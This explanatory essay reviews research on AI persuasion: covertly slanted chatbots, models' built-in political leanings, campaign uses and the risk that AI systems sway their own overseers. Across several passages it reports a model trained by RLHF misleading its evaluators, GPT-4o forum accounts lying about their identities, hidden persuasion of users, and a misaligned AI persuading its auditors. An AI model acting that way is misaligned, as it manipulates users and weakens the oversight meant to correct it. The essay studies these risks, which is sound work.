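In almost all of these experiments, people had agreed to spend several minutes discussing a policy, a candidate or a dilemma with a model that argued for one side. In most ordinary chatbot use, people ask for things like a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, and politics comes up only now and then. A company that wanted to influence its users could quietly slant its chatbot's political answers, month after month. Researchers had little evidence on how well that would work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that few teams had followed people over time and that most had prioritized tight experimental control over realism.

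### Eight weeks of slanted answers

Joshua Kalla, who had worked on the Miami canvassing study, tested covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's prior view without revealing its aim. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation with a model that openly tried to persuade them.

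Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The design avoids several common problems. Kalla preregistered the experiment, tested both kinds of persuasion on the same pool of people, and controlled for regression to the mean by including a comparison group that used an unmodified chatbot.

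It is less clear whether the covert effect is real. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be up to about 0.085 standard deviations. The measured effect of 0.034 would then be hard to distinguish from zero. But the true average is unlikely to be much above 0.12, a third of the overt effect.

### Rare arguments or weak ones

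The average covert effect depends on how many people raised the subject and on how far the chatbot moved them:

average effect = share of users who discuss the policy × effect on those who do

The averages alone fit two different explanations. If one user in ten brought up the policy, and the hidden arguments moved those users as much as an overt conversation would, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. If every user brought it up, the hidden arguments would have to be about ten times weaker than overt ones to produce the same average.

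The difference matters a great deal for someone who discusses the same subject with a chatbot every day, but hardly at all for a country where a popular chatbot was slanted, because users there would probably raise the policy about as often as Kalla's participants did.

Covert persuasion may also be weaker because it has to stay hidden. The AI models that out-persuaded human experts made about 37 factual claims per conversation. If someone asked a chatbot how to fill in a form and it made that many claims against a tax, the attempt to persuade would be obvious.

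The comparison also depends on when the effects were measured. An overt conversation has its largest effect just after it ends, whereas hidden arguments from the first week have had seven weeks to fade. If Kalla's overt effect faded as fast as the effects in the two British policy studies, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month and 0.05 after most of a year. Covert persuasion that continued throughout might by then have had an effect of similar size.

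### Whether small pushes add up

Eight weeks is short compared with the years that people may spend with a chatbot, so it matters whether the small pushes accumulate. Suppose a user gets one push of size *a* every week, and *s*(*k*) is the share of a push that is left after *k* weeks. Just after the last of *n* pushes, the total effect is

effect after *n* weeks = *a* × [*s*(0) + *s*(1) + … + *s*(*n* − 1)]

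The table uses two invented patterns of fading. In both, about 40 per cent of a push is left after four weeks, as in the policy study with a one-month follow-up. In the first pattern, a fifth of what remains disappears every week, so eventually nothing is left. In the second, 14 per cent of each push never fades and the rest fades somewhat faster than in the first. For both patterns, we assume that the 0.034 is a real effect and choose *a* to match it.

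| Time with the slanted chatbot | Every push fades completely | 14 per cent of every push is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1 year | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 years | 0.04 | 0.21 |

In the first case, the effect has nearly reached its maximum after eight weeks, and further exposure only maintains it. In the second, the effect keeps growing, and after three years it is more than half the size of Kalla's overt effect. An eight-week experiment is too short to show which case is closer to the truth. A longer experiment could show this, as could a follow-up some months after people had stopped using the slanted chatbot.

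### Models with no instruction to persuade

A chatbot can also influence people when nobody wants it to. Models pick up political leanings in training, and these can show in their answers. *The AI's Poker Face* tested whether such a leaning is enough to change people's opinions. British participants rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers gave the model no position for one group. For two others, they told it to maintain one of the two positions if it could, but not to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

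Compared with the control group, people whose model held that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. Those whose model held the opposite view moved only 0.38 points. The model with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", with a larger effect on those who had disagreed with that view. The control group had also put their opinions into words, so reflection alone does not easily explain the shift.

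The model argued much better for the side it already leaned towards. When its position was that feminism had gone too far, it responded to the reasons given by 92 per cent of the people who agreed with it but only about a quarter of those who disagreed, with whom it often changed the subject. The researchers acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for that position, and that some participants may have felt social pressure to give a progressive answer.

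Participants rated the conversations as about equally persuasive in all three groups, although one model had changed people's opinions more than twice as much as the others. Nearly all the conversations contained flattery, which made people enjoy them more but had no detectable association with how much their opinions changed.

The same paper cites earlier experiments in which politically biased models shifted users' opinions and biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their noticing. A writing assistant can have this influence during an ordinary task, since the user is trying to finish a text and may not think of the suggestions as arguments.

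Other evidence suggests that a model's default political leaning has little effect when people are looking for information. In the experiments in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for a side persuaded people, but one that only provided information did not. This is stronger than an ordinary null result because the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

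The two results may differ because people spent different amounts of time on the disputed question. Ten minutes of talk about whether feminism has gone too far gives even a slight leaning many chances to show, while someone who asks for facts may get an answer with little slant. GPT-4o may also have an unusually clear leaning on feminism. Kalla's experiment is closer to the informational chats in this respect, although its chatbot was deliberately slanted.

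Users also change what the chatbot says. In an experiment with 266 people, reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), those who discussed controversial topics with a standard or a personalised chatbot barely shifted their opinions. Both sides changed their stance less often as the conversation went on. When participants reasoned step by step, they got the model to change its response 41 per cent of the time. In everyday use, a user who disagrees with a chatbot may well get it to agree with them. This would limit the chatbot's ability to change the user's mind, but it could also make the user more confident in their existing view, as Beth Barnes feared in 2021.

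None of this shows how long unrequested influence lasts. The voice experiment measured opinions only right after the conversation. Kalla's eight weeks are how long the exposure lasted, not how long any change lasted afterward.

### Four weekly conversations about one subject

*Talk2AI* comes closer to regular, intensive use. Carrillo and colleagues assigned each of their Italian participants one of four models and one of three subjects: climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each participant discussed that subject with that model in four weekly sessions of ten turns each. The models had no fixed position to defend, but they had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument and never let the participant change the subject. On-screen cards encouraged participants to argue back.

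After every session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

These questions are a poor measure of whether persuasion builds up. The opinion-change rating doesn't record direction, so someone who became surer that the climate is warming and someone who began to doubt it could both answer 50. The conviction rating does, but participants gave it only after each conversation. The study also had no control group, so a gradual drift in conviction could come from answering the same question four weeks in a row.

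A sample record that Carrillo and colleagues published shows how self-reports can leave it unclear whether a person changed their mind. The participant rated their conviction in their initial arguments at 100, the maximum, but also rated the change in their opinion at 50. Their written thoughts on climate change read like an encyclopaedia entry and included a bulleted list of causes.

The data are more useful for comparing people. According to *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, participants who were more susceptible to changing their opinions were more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed hard thinking more. People who enjoy hard thinking may engage more with an argument, or may be more willing to admit that it affected them.

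### Why the large effects have not appeared outside

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from public events. If AI can out-argue the best human persuaders, and every campaign and intelligence agency can buy access to it, its effects should be visible. Tadepalli looked for them in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations.

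US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this but lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. In one campaign, 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept texting for an hour or more. Abroad, some of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

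The text-message figures are the most informative because they concern the same kind of conversation as the experiments. Even for these figures, an hour is a very strict standard, since conversations in the British policy study averaged nine minutes. The advertisements are less informative because an advertisement is a one-way message, even if AI made it, and one-way messages persuade less than conversations do.

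The election results are even weaker evidence. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls that miss by four points are too inaccurate to reveal a shift of a few tenths of a point.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. Tadepalli also suspects that people willing to take part do not hold their views very strongly. But weakly held views cannot explain the gap between the covert and overt groups in Kalla's experiment. Random assignment put the same sort of people in both groups, so the gap came from the type of contact.

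Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that getting people to listen is much harder than persuading them once they do. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but it is small given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, also says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

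Another possible explanation is that people change their ratings but not what they do, though the evidence for this is mixed. In the experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. So the effects can extend to behaviour, at least when the action is easy and people can take it immediately. But the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour, so studies of attitudes are a poor guide to which conversations will lead people to act.

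### Two replies

One reply is that experiments understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o based on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those by human users. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, and these changed minds at about the 98th percentile. The accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

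The two percentiles measure different things, since one reflects contractors' opinions of arguments and the other reflects whether people changed their minds. The forum's users had also asked to hear the other side, and campaigns lack such an audience. The Zurich trial therefore suggests that a dishonest model can persuade better than laboratory tests imply once it has people's attention, but it does not show how a model could get that attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

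*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) cites a survey in which 42 per cent of US adults said they use AI to ask questions. Someone who wants to influence these people can do so by affecting the answers they get, without having to start a conversation. Werdmuller describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. When the *Washington Post* tested several chatbots before the midterms, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides but often linked to the site in a second round of tests.

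Campaigns have noticed this opportunity too. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people to stand for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system for this purpose, so he has an interest in people believing the claim. Neither the newspaper's tests nor Haines's experience shows that the answers changed anyone's vote.

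Still, a small effect on many people can outweigh a large effect on a few. Suppose a campaign texted a million voters and 1.7 per cent replied. If its chatbot moved those 17,000 people by 21 percentage points, as Kalla's overt conversation did, it would change about 3,600 answers. A hidden slant that moved a million regular users by 1 point would change 10,000. This calculation is generous, because the 1 point may be due to chance and preferences between well-known candidates are harder to move than views on a policy. But it shows why Kalla's result is less reassuring about the total effect of a chatbot with very many users than about its effect on any one of them.

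## What the experiments imply for people who oversee AI

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had no part in building or checking AI systems, but the worry that AI safety researchers raised in 2018 was about overseers. The experiments apply to overseers only if seven claims are all true.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Conversations with AI models change people's minds | Strong |
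| Part of the change lasts | Strong for about a month, thin beyond that |
| The change reaches values | Weak |
| Overseers respond as the participants did | Fairly good for factual judgments, none for values |
| Overseers' work resembles the treatment | Depends on the job |
| The system pushes in a consistent direction | Fairly good for a push towards approving its answers, weak for a push towards a moral view |
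| Nothing corrects the change | Weak where overseers learn the right answers, stronger where nobody knows them |

The conclusion about values depends on every step in this argument, so it is no better supported than the weakest step. The more modest conclusion that models can change what overseers believe to be true doesn't depend on the claim about values, and the evidence for it is much better.

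### From a conversation to an overseer's values

There is little doubt that conversations change minds and that some of the change lasts for weeks. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the effect on policy views remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found somewhat slower fading in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, with about 57 per cent of a chatbot's effect left after five weeks. Only one team has followed people for much longer, and it found that 14 per cent of the effect remained.

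The evidence on values is much weaker than the evidence on beliefs. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues followed people for only two weeks, and neither team clearly showed a change in anything beyond people's judgments about particular cases.

This gap matters less than it seems for some kinds of oversight, because training uses raters' verdicts. If a rater comes to accept broken confidences more often, her ratings will push the next model in that direction even if her values haven't changed. A change in her values would matter more when she has to decide something that no earlier conversation covered, such as whether a new kind of system is safe to release.

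### How far overseers resemble the participants

Overseers often know more about the work they check than a survey volunteer knows about a policy, and knowledge seems to help a little. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. Because these figures measure AI's lead over humans, they don't show directly how far AI moved the better-informed people. The better-informed people in a sample of the public may also know far less than a specialist.

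In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the model argued for, while frequent users changed theirs less. Overseers are presumably frequent users, which is mildly reassuring. But some will have come to trust a system because it is usually right, and that trust may make them easier to persuade.

Enjoying hard thinking, a desirable trait in an auditor, does not clearly protect people from being persuaded by a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people with this trait were best at resisting a model's arguments, but the analysis of the Italian weekly conversations found that they were more susceptible.

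Doctors are a better comparison for people who oversee AI than volunteers are, since they have professional training and answer for their decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only about 65 per cent of the time. Physicians resisted 92 per cent of the wrong advice that came without a supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the wrong advice that came with one. They also accepted good advice more often when it had a citation (77 per cent against 34), so they seem to have treated a citation as a sign of quality whether the advice was right or wrong. However, the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways too.

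Training physicians to use AI did not fully protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had planted serious errors in the advice that one group received, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

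In two studies of doctors who read medical images, experience protected against wrong suggestions, but much more in one study than in the other. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent and very experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI system strongly affected inexperienced readers but did not change very experienced readers' ratings. That study had only nine readers across three levels of experience, so the mammogram result deserves more weight.

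Hospitals may also be less vulnerable than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. Doctors' notes were almost indistinguishable whether or not the consultation used the chatbot, and the researchers detected no change in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

All these studies tested whether an expert goes along with a machine on the case at hand, not whether the expert's own beliefs change in a lasting way. Professional content moderators provide a closer test, because they judge text for a living and their decisions can become training data. Some former moderators have told a reporter that the material they reviewed gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested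 whether moderators are more likely to believe a claim simply because they have seen it before.

In one experiment, 199 content moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19. After an unrelated task, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and of 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 per cent of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3 per cent of the new ones. The effect is small, but it appeared without anyone arguing for the headlines. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long the added belief lasts.

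None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, measured overseers' values before and after they worked with an AI system. The closest before-and-after measurements are of experts' opinions of AI itself, which became more favourable in one study and less favourable in another. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91 to 99 per cent after they tried it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians tried a tool that estimates how far a pregnancy has advanced, and their comfort with using such tools fell from 4.30 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. The direction of change may depend on how well a tool performs and how it presents its answers.

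### What overseers have to read

Ordinary users can avoid an openly persuasive conversation, as Kalla pointed out, but some overseers can't, because amplified oversight can require them to read a system's case for its own answer. A judge of a debate between two AI systems has to follow their arguments, and an auditor who asks why an agent deleted a file will get an explanation that the agent wrote.

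Much other oversight, such as picking the better of two summaries or checking that a program runs, contains no argument. Raters who do read moral arguments may read about so many subjects that any one of their views comes up only a few times a year, whereas the conversations in the expert study each stayed on one policy and had a median length of 14 minutes. For these raters, Kalla's small covert effect is probably a better guide than the large overt one.

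An AI system can change people's judgment without arguing. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants a simulated medical task and suggestions from a biased AI. Participants kept making the AI's errors after the suggestions stopped. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They switched in about a third of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, and their own judgments became more biased. These simple visual tasks are very different from moral questions, but they show that a rater's judgment isn't necessarily safe from influence when the rater sees only a model's answers and not its reasons.

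Overseers may be more suspicious than volunteers because their job is to find faults, but it is uncertain how much suspicion alone protects them. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. A pointed warning of political bias worked better in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but most of the effect remained.

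Tomaino's participants saw little point in arguing with an AI. An overseer has more reason to argue back, because her objections can change the model, at least in its next version. It is less certain that arguing back protects her from being persuaded, since other experiments gave mixed results.

Accountability probably also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount contrary information. The size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. For example, an auditor who signs a public report has more reason to check a claim than a rater who never learns how her ratings were used.

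Developers can also ask several overseers to judge the same answer, but this protects only against errors the overseers don't share. Suppose 25 overseers each miss the right rating by about 10 points, at random. The error in their average is then about 2 points (10 ÷ √25). If the same system has also pushed all 25 overseers 7 points in one direction, that 7-point shift remains in the average no matter how many more are added. To protect against this shared error, the developer would need some overseers who had not read that system's arguments.

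### Adding up repeated conversations

An overseer may discuss the same kind of question with the same system every month for years. Nobody has measured how such a schedule affects people's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as a question for future research, and Carrillo and colleagues ran four weekly sessions without a control group. A simple model with illustrative numbers can at least show which facts would matter.

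Suppose that each monthly conversation moves an overseer 10 points towards some view, and that a share *r* of her total shift is left a month later. Then

shift after this conversation = 10 + *r* × shift after the previous one

If this continues, the shift approaches a peak of 10 ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share retained. With 40 per cent retained, the peak is 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7 points.

| Share retained each month | After conversation 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Peak | Just before the next conversation, at the peak |
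|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 10 | 14 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 14 per cent | 10 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1.6 |

The 40 per cent comes from the one-month follow-up of the policy conversations. The 14 per cent is the share that remained after five to ten months. Using it as a monthly rate makes the shift fade much faster than it actually did, so the second row is a deliberately low case.

In both rows, the overseer's shift is almost at its peak after three conversations. Repetition adds only modestly to the effect of a single conversation and mainly keeps the shift from disappearing. In the higher row, an overseer who rates answers at random times during the month is always at least 6.7 points from where she would otherwise be.

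The model assumes that shifts add up, so the tenth conversation moves her as far as the first. This probably overstates the AI's influence, because the AI may run out of new arguments and she has less room to move each time. In the expert study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable to a policy and 3.7 among those who started out more favourable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think that a lack of room may explain part of this difference.

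The assumption that the fifth conversation on a subject works as well as the first matters most when conversations are frequent. If the same 10-point shift happened every week and faded at the same speed, the peak would be about 49 points. That figure seems too high, because an argument probably becomes less persuasive when people hear it every week.

The model's estimate could also be too low, because the total would keep growing if part of every shift were permanent, as with the slanted chatbot. If 14 per cent of each shift were permanent and 40 per cent were still left after one month, the total would reach about 29 points after twelve monthly conversations.

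### Which way the system pushes

Shifts in an overseer's views can add up only if they go in the same direction. If a system's explanations make an overseer stricter about privacy one week and more relaxed the next, the shifts mostly cancel out. Researchers usually chose the direction in the persuasion experiments, but in real oversight something else would have to determine it.

Training can itself push people towards approving of a system's answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. This training raised human approval without necessarily making the answers more correct. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers as right, and on one task they more often did so with complete confidence, although no one had told the model to deceive them. When the researchers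 used a better reward, the model misled people far less often. The models are old by now, but the same incentive exists wherever developers reward approval from raters who cannot properly check the answers.

A push towards a moral or political view is harder to establish. GPT-4o's ordinary leaning on feminism moved people's opinions in the voice experiment, so a model can change opinions without being told to persuade. But a model's leaning on one subject is weak evidence of its leaning on others, and models from different companies may lean differently. The danger is greatest for a developer whose overseers all use its own model, because a leaning in that model would reach all of them and then pass through their ratings into the next version.

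A system with bad aims might also deliberately try to persuade people, such as its auditors. Tadepalli describes a related fear, that an AI unable to act in the world could convince people to act on its behalf. The experiments make this more worrying because they show that models can persuade people, but they did not test whether a model would use that ability against its overseers without being told to.

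### What could correct an overseer

The surest way to correct a misleading model's influence is to show people the right answers. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a model. Depending on the group, the model had a record of being helpful or misleading. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the misleading one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they followed the misleading model 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, though statistically the two were about equally persuasive. People started out trusting the models and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

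An engineer reviewing code gets such evidence when a program crashes, but a rater judging whether an answer about euthanasia is fair gets none. The same may be true of an auditor assessing a research plan that is too difficult for her. Amplified oversight is meant for this kind of work, so developers would lack the best form of correction where they most need it.

Hearing opposing arguments can help people judge disputed claims more accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading arguments by GPT-4o. In some sessions a single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random, and in others two advisers argued against each other. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after the debates, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in the sessions with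 one adviser.

Debate most clearly protected judges whose views on COVID-19 were close to the scientific consensus. Their right answers became wrong in 22.9 per cent of sessions with a lone adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates. For judges with sceptical views, the two formats did not differ reliably. Rahman and colleagues studied lay people and measured their factual judgments straight away, so it is still unclear whether debate would protect an expert's moral views. Still, an overseer who reads only a system's defence of its own answer is like a judge with one adviser, and developers can easily change that.

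Asking about accuracy first may also help. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, Lin, Savio and colleagues asked some of them to judge how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, when they first saw them. Having already seen a false headline no longer made these moderators more likely to believe it. Developers could likewise ask raters whether an answer is true before asking whether they like it. For moral questions, though, it is unclear what raters would check.

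General warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which pooled many experiments on repeated claims, found that telling people some of the statements might be false made no reliable difference. Warnings may be most useful when people can spot the errors themselves.

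### When a changed overseer is a better one

An overseer who never changed her mind couldn't reliably judge work beyond her own ability, because she would reject every correct answer that contradicted her beliefs. So if a system changes her views, she may have learned something rather than been corrupted.

An overseer's feeling that she has learned a lot from a model is a poor guide to whether its claims were accurate. In the expert study, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Simon draws a more useful distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. But an overseer who gets 37 factual claims in 15 minutes can't inspect most of them, even if they are all honest.

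When a conversation with a language model changes someone's view, it helps to ask whether an independent check supports the new view, and whether the same system could have moved the person just as far in the opposite direction. If it could have, the new view shows which side the system took but is little evidence of which side is right.

A man might give up his belief that the US government staged the September 11 attacks after a conversation like those in the 2024 study. Independent evidence supports his new view, so he is now a better judge of this subject. But without a rule requiring accuracy, models could move undecided people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it, so he was lucky that the model's instructions led it to argue against his belief.

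The results from the COVID-19 judges suggest that when advisers have real sources to cite, correct advice is more persuasive than wrong advice, but wrong advice still often succeeds. When a lone adviser correctly disagreed with a judge, the judge switched to the right answer about 75 per cent of the time. When the adviser wrongly disagreed, judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 51 per cent of the time. An overseer who responded to advice at these rates would learn a good deal from an honest system but would be a weak safeguard against a dishonest one.

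People who learn from an AI system can become worse at checking it, even when what they learn is correct. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Toronto children's hospital, who oversaw a model that predicts how severe a kidney condition is. This was a silent trial, so nobody used the model's predictions to treat patients. After seeing many of the predictions, Rickard found she could anticipate them. Over three years, the share of children with the condition whom she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The research team calls this "induced belief revision" and attributes it to her exposure to the model, though the case involves one person and no control group. The change was an improvement if the children who avoided the scan did not need it.

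Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misdiagnoses 10 per cent of cases and the clinician overseeing it misdiagnoses 20 per cent, with no connection between their errors. She misses a fifth of the model's mistakes, or 2 per cent of all cases. If she then learns to judge exactly as the model does, her own error rate halves to 10 per cent, but she no longer catches any of the model's mistakes, so the share of cases in which the model's mistake goes undetected rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Rickard's team recommends limiting how far a model can influence a user, so that clinical judgment stays distinct from the model's predictions.

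Changes in moral views are harder to judge than changes in belief about conspiracies. Take a woman in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues who used to refuse to smother the baby to save the townspeople, but accepts it after talking with the outcome-based chatbot. Fact-checking can't settle whether her new view is better. A computer chose her chatbot at random, and the rule-based one pushed people the other way. In both this experiment and the one in Hong Kong, the direction of the change mostly reflects the chatbot's instructions.

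That doesn't make her new view wrong. People also get moral views from parents and teachers they didn't choose, and sometimes those views are good. Some moral changes depend on a belief that others can examine. The participants who came to care more about digital humans had partly changed their minds about whether such beings can suffer, and an overseer could ask for evidence on that point.

Where no such belief is involved, an overseer can still test the change in her moral view. She can hear the strongest case for her old view and see whether she still holds the new one. She can apply the new view to cases the chatbot never mentioned and ask whether she accepts the results. She can also find out how the system steered her. The man who gave up his conspiracy theory can learn that the model was instructed to debunk it and still have good evidence against it. But a participant who learns that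 a chatbot argued for leniency only because her first rating was above 5 has lost much of her reason to trust the change. Researchers have not run these tests on people whose moral views changed after talking with a chatbot. Until an overseer's new moral view has passed them, a developer has no good reason to give it more weight in training than the view she held before.
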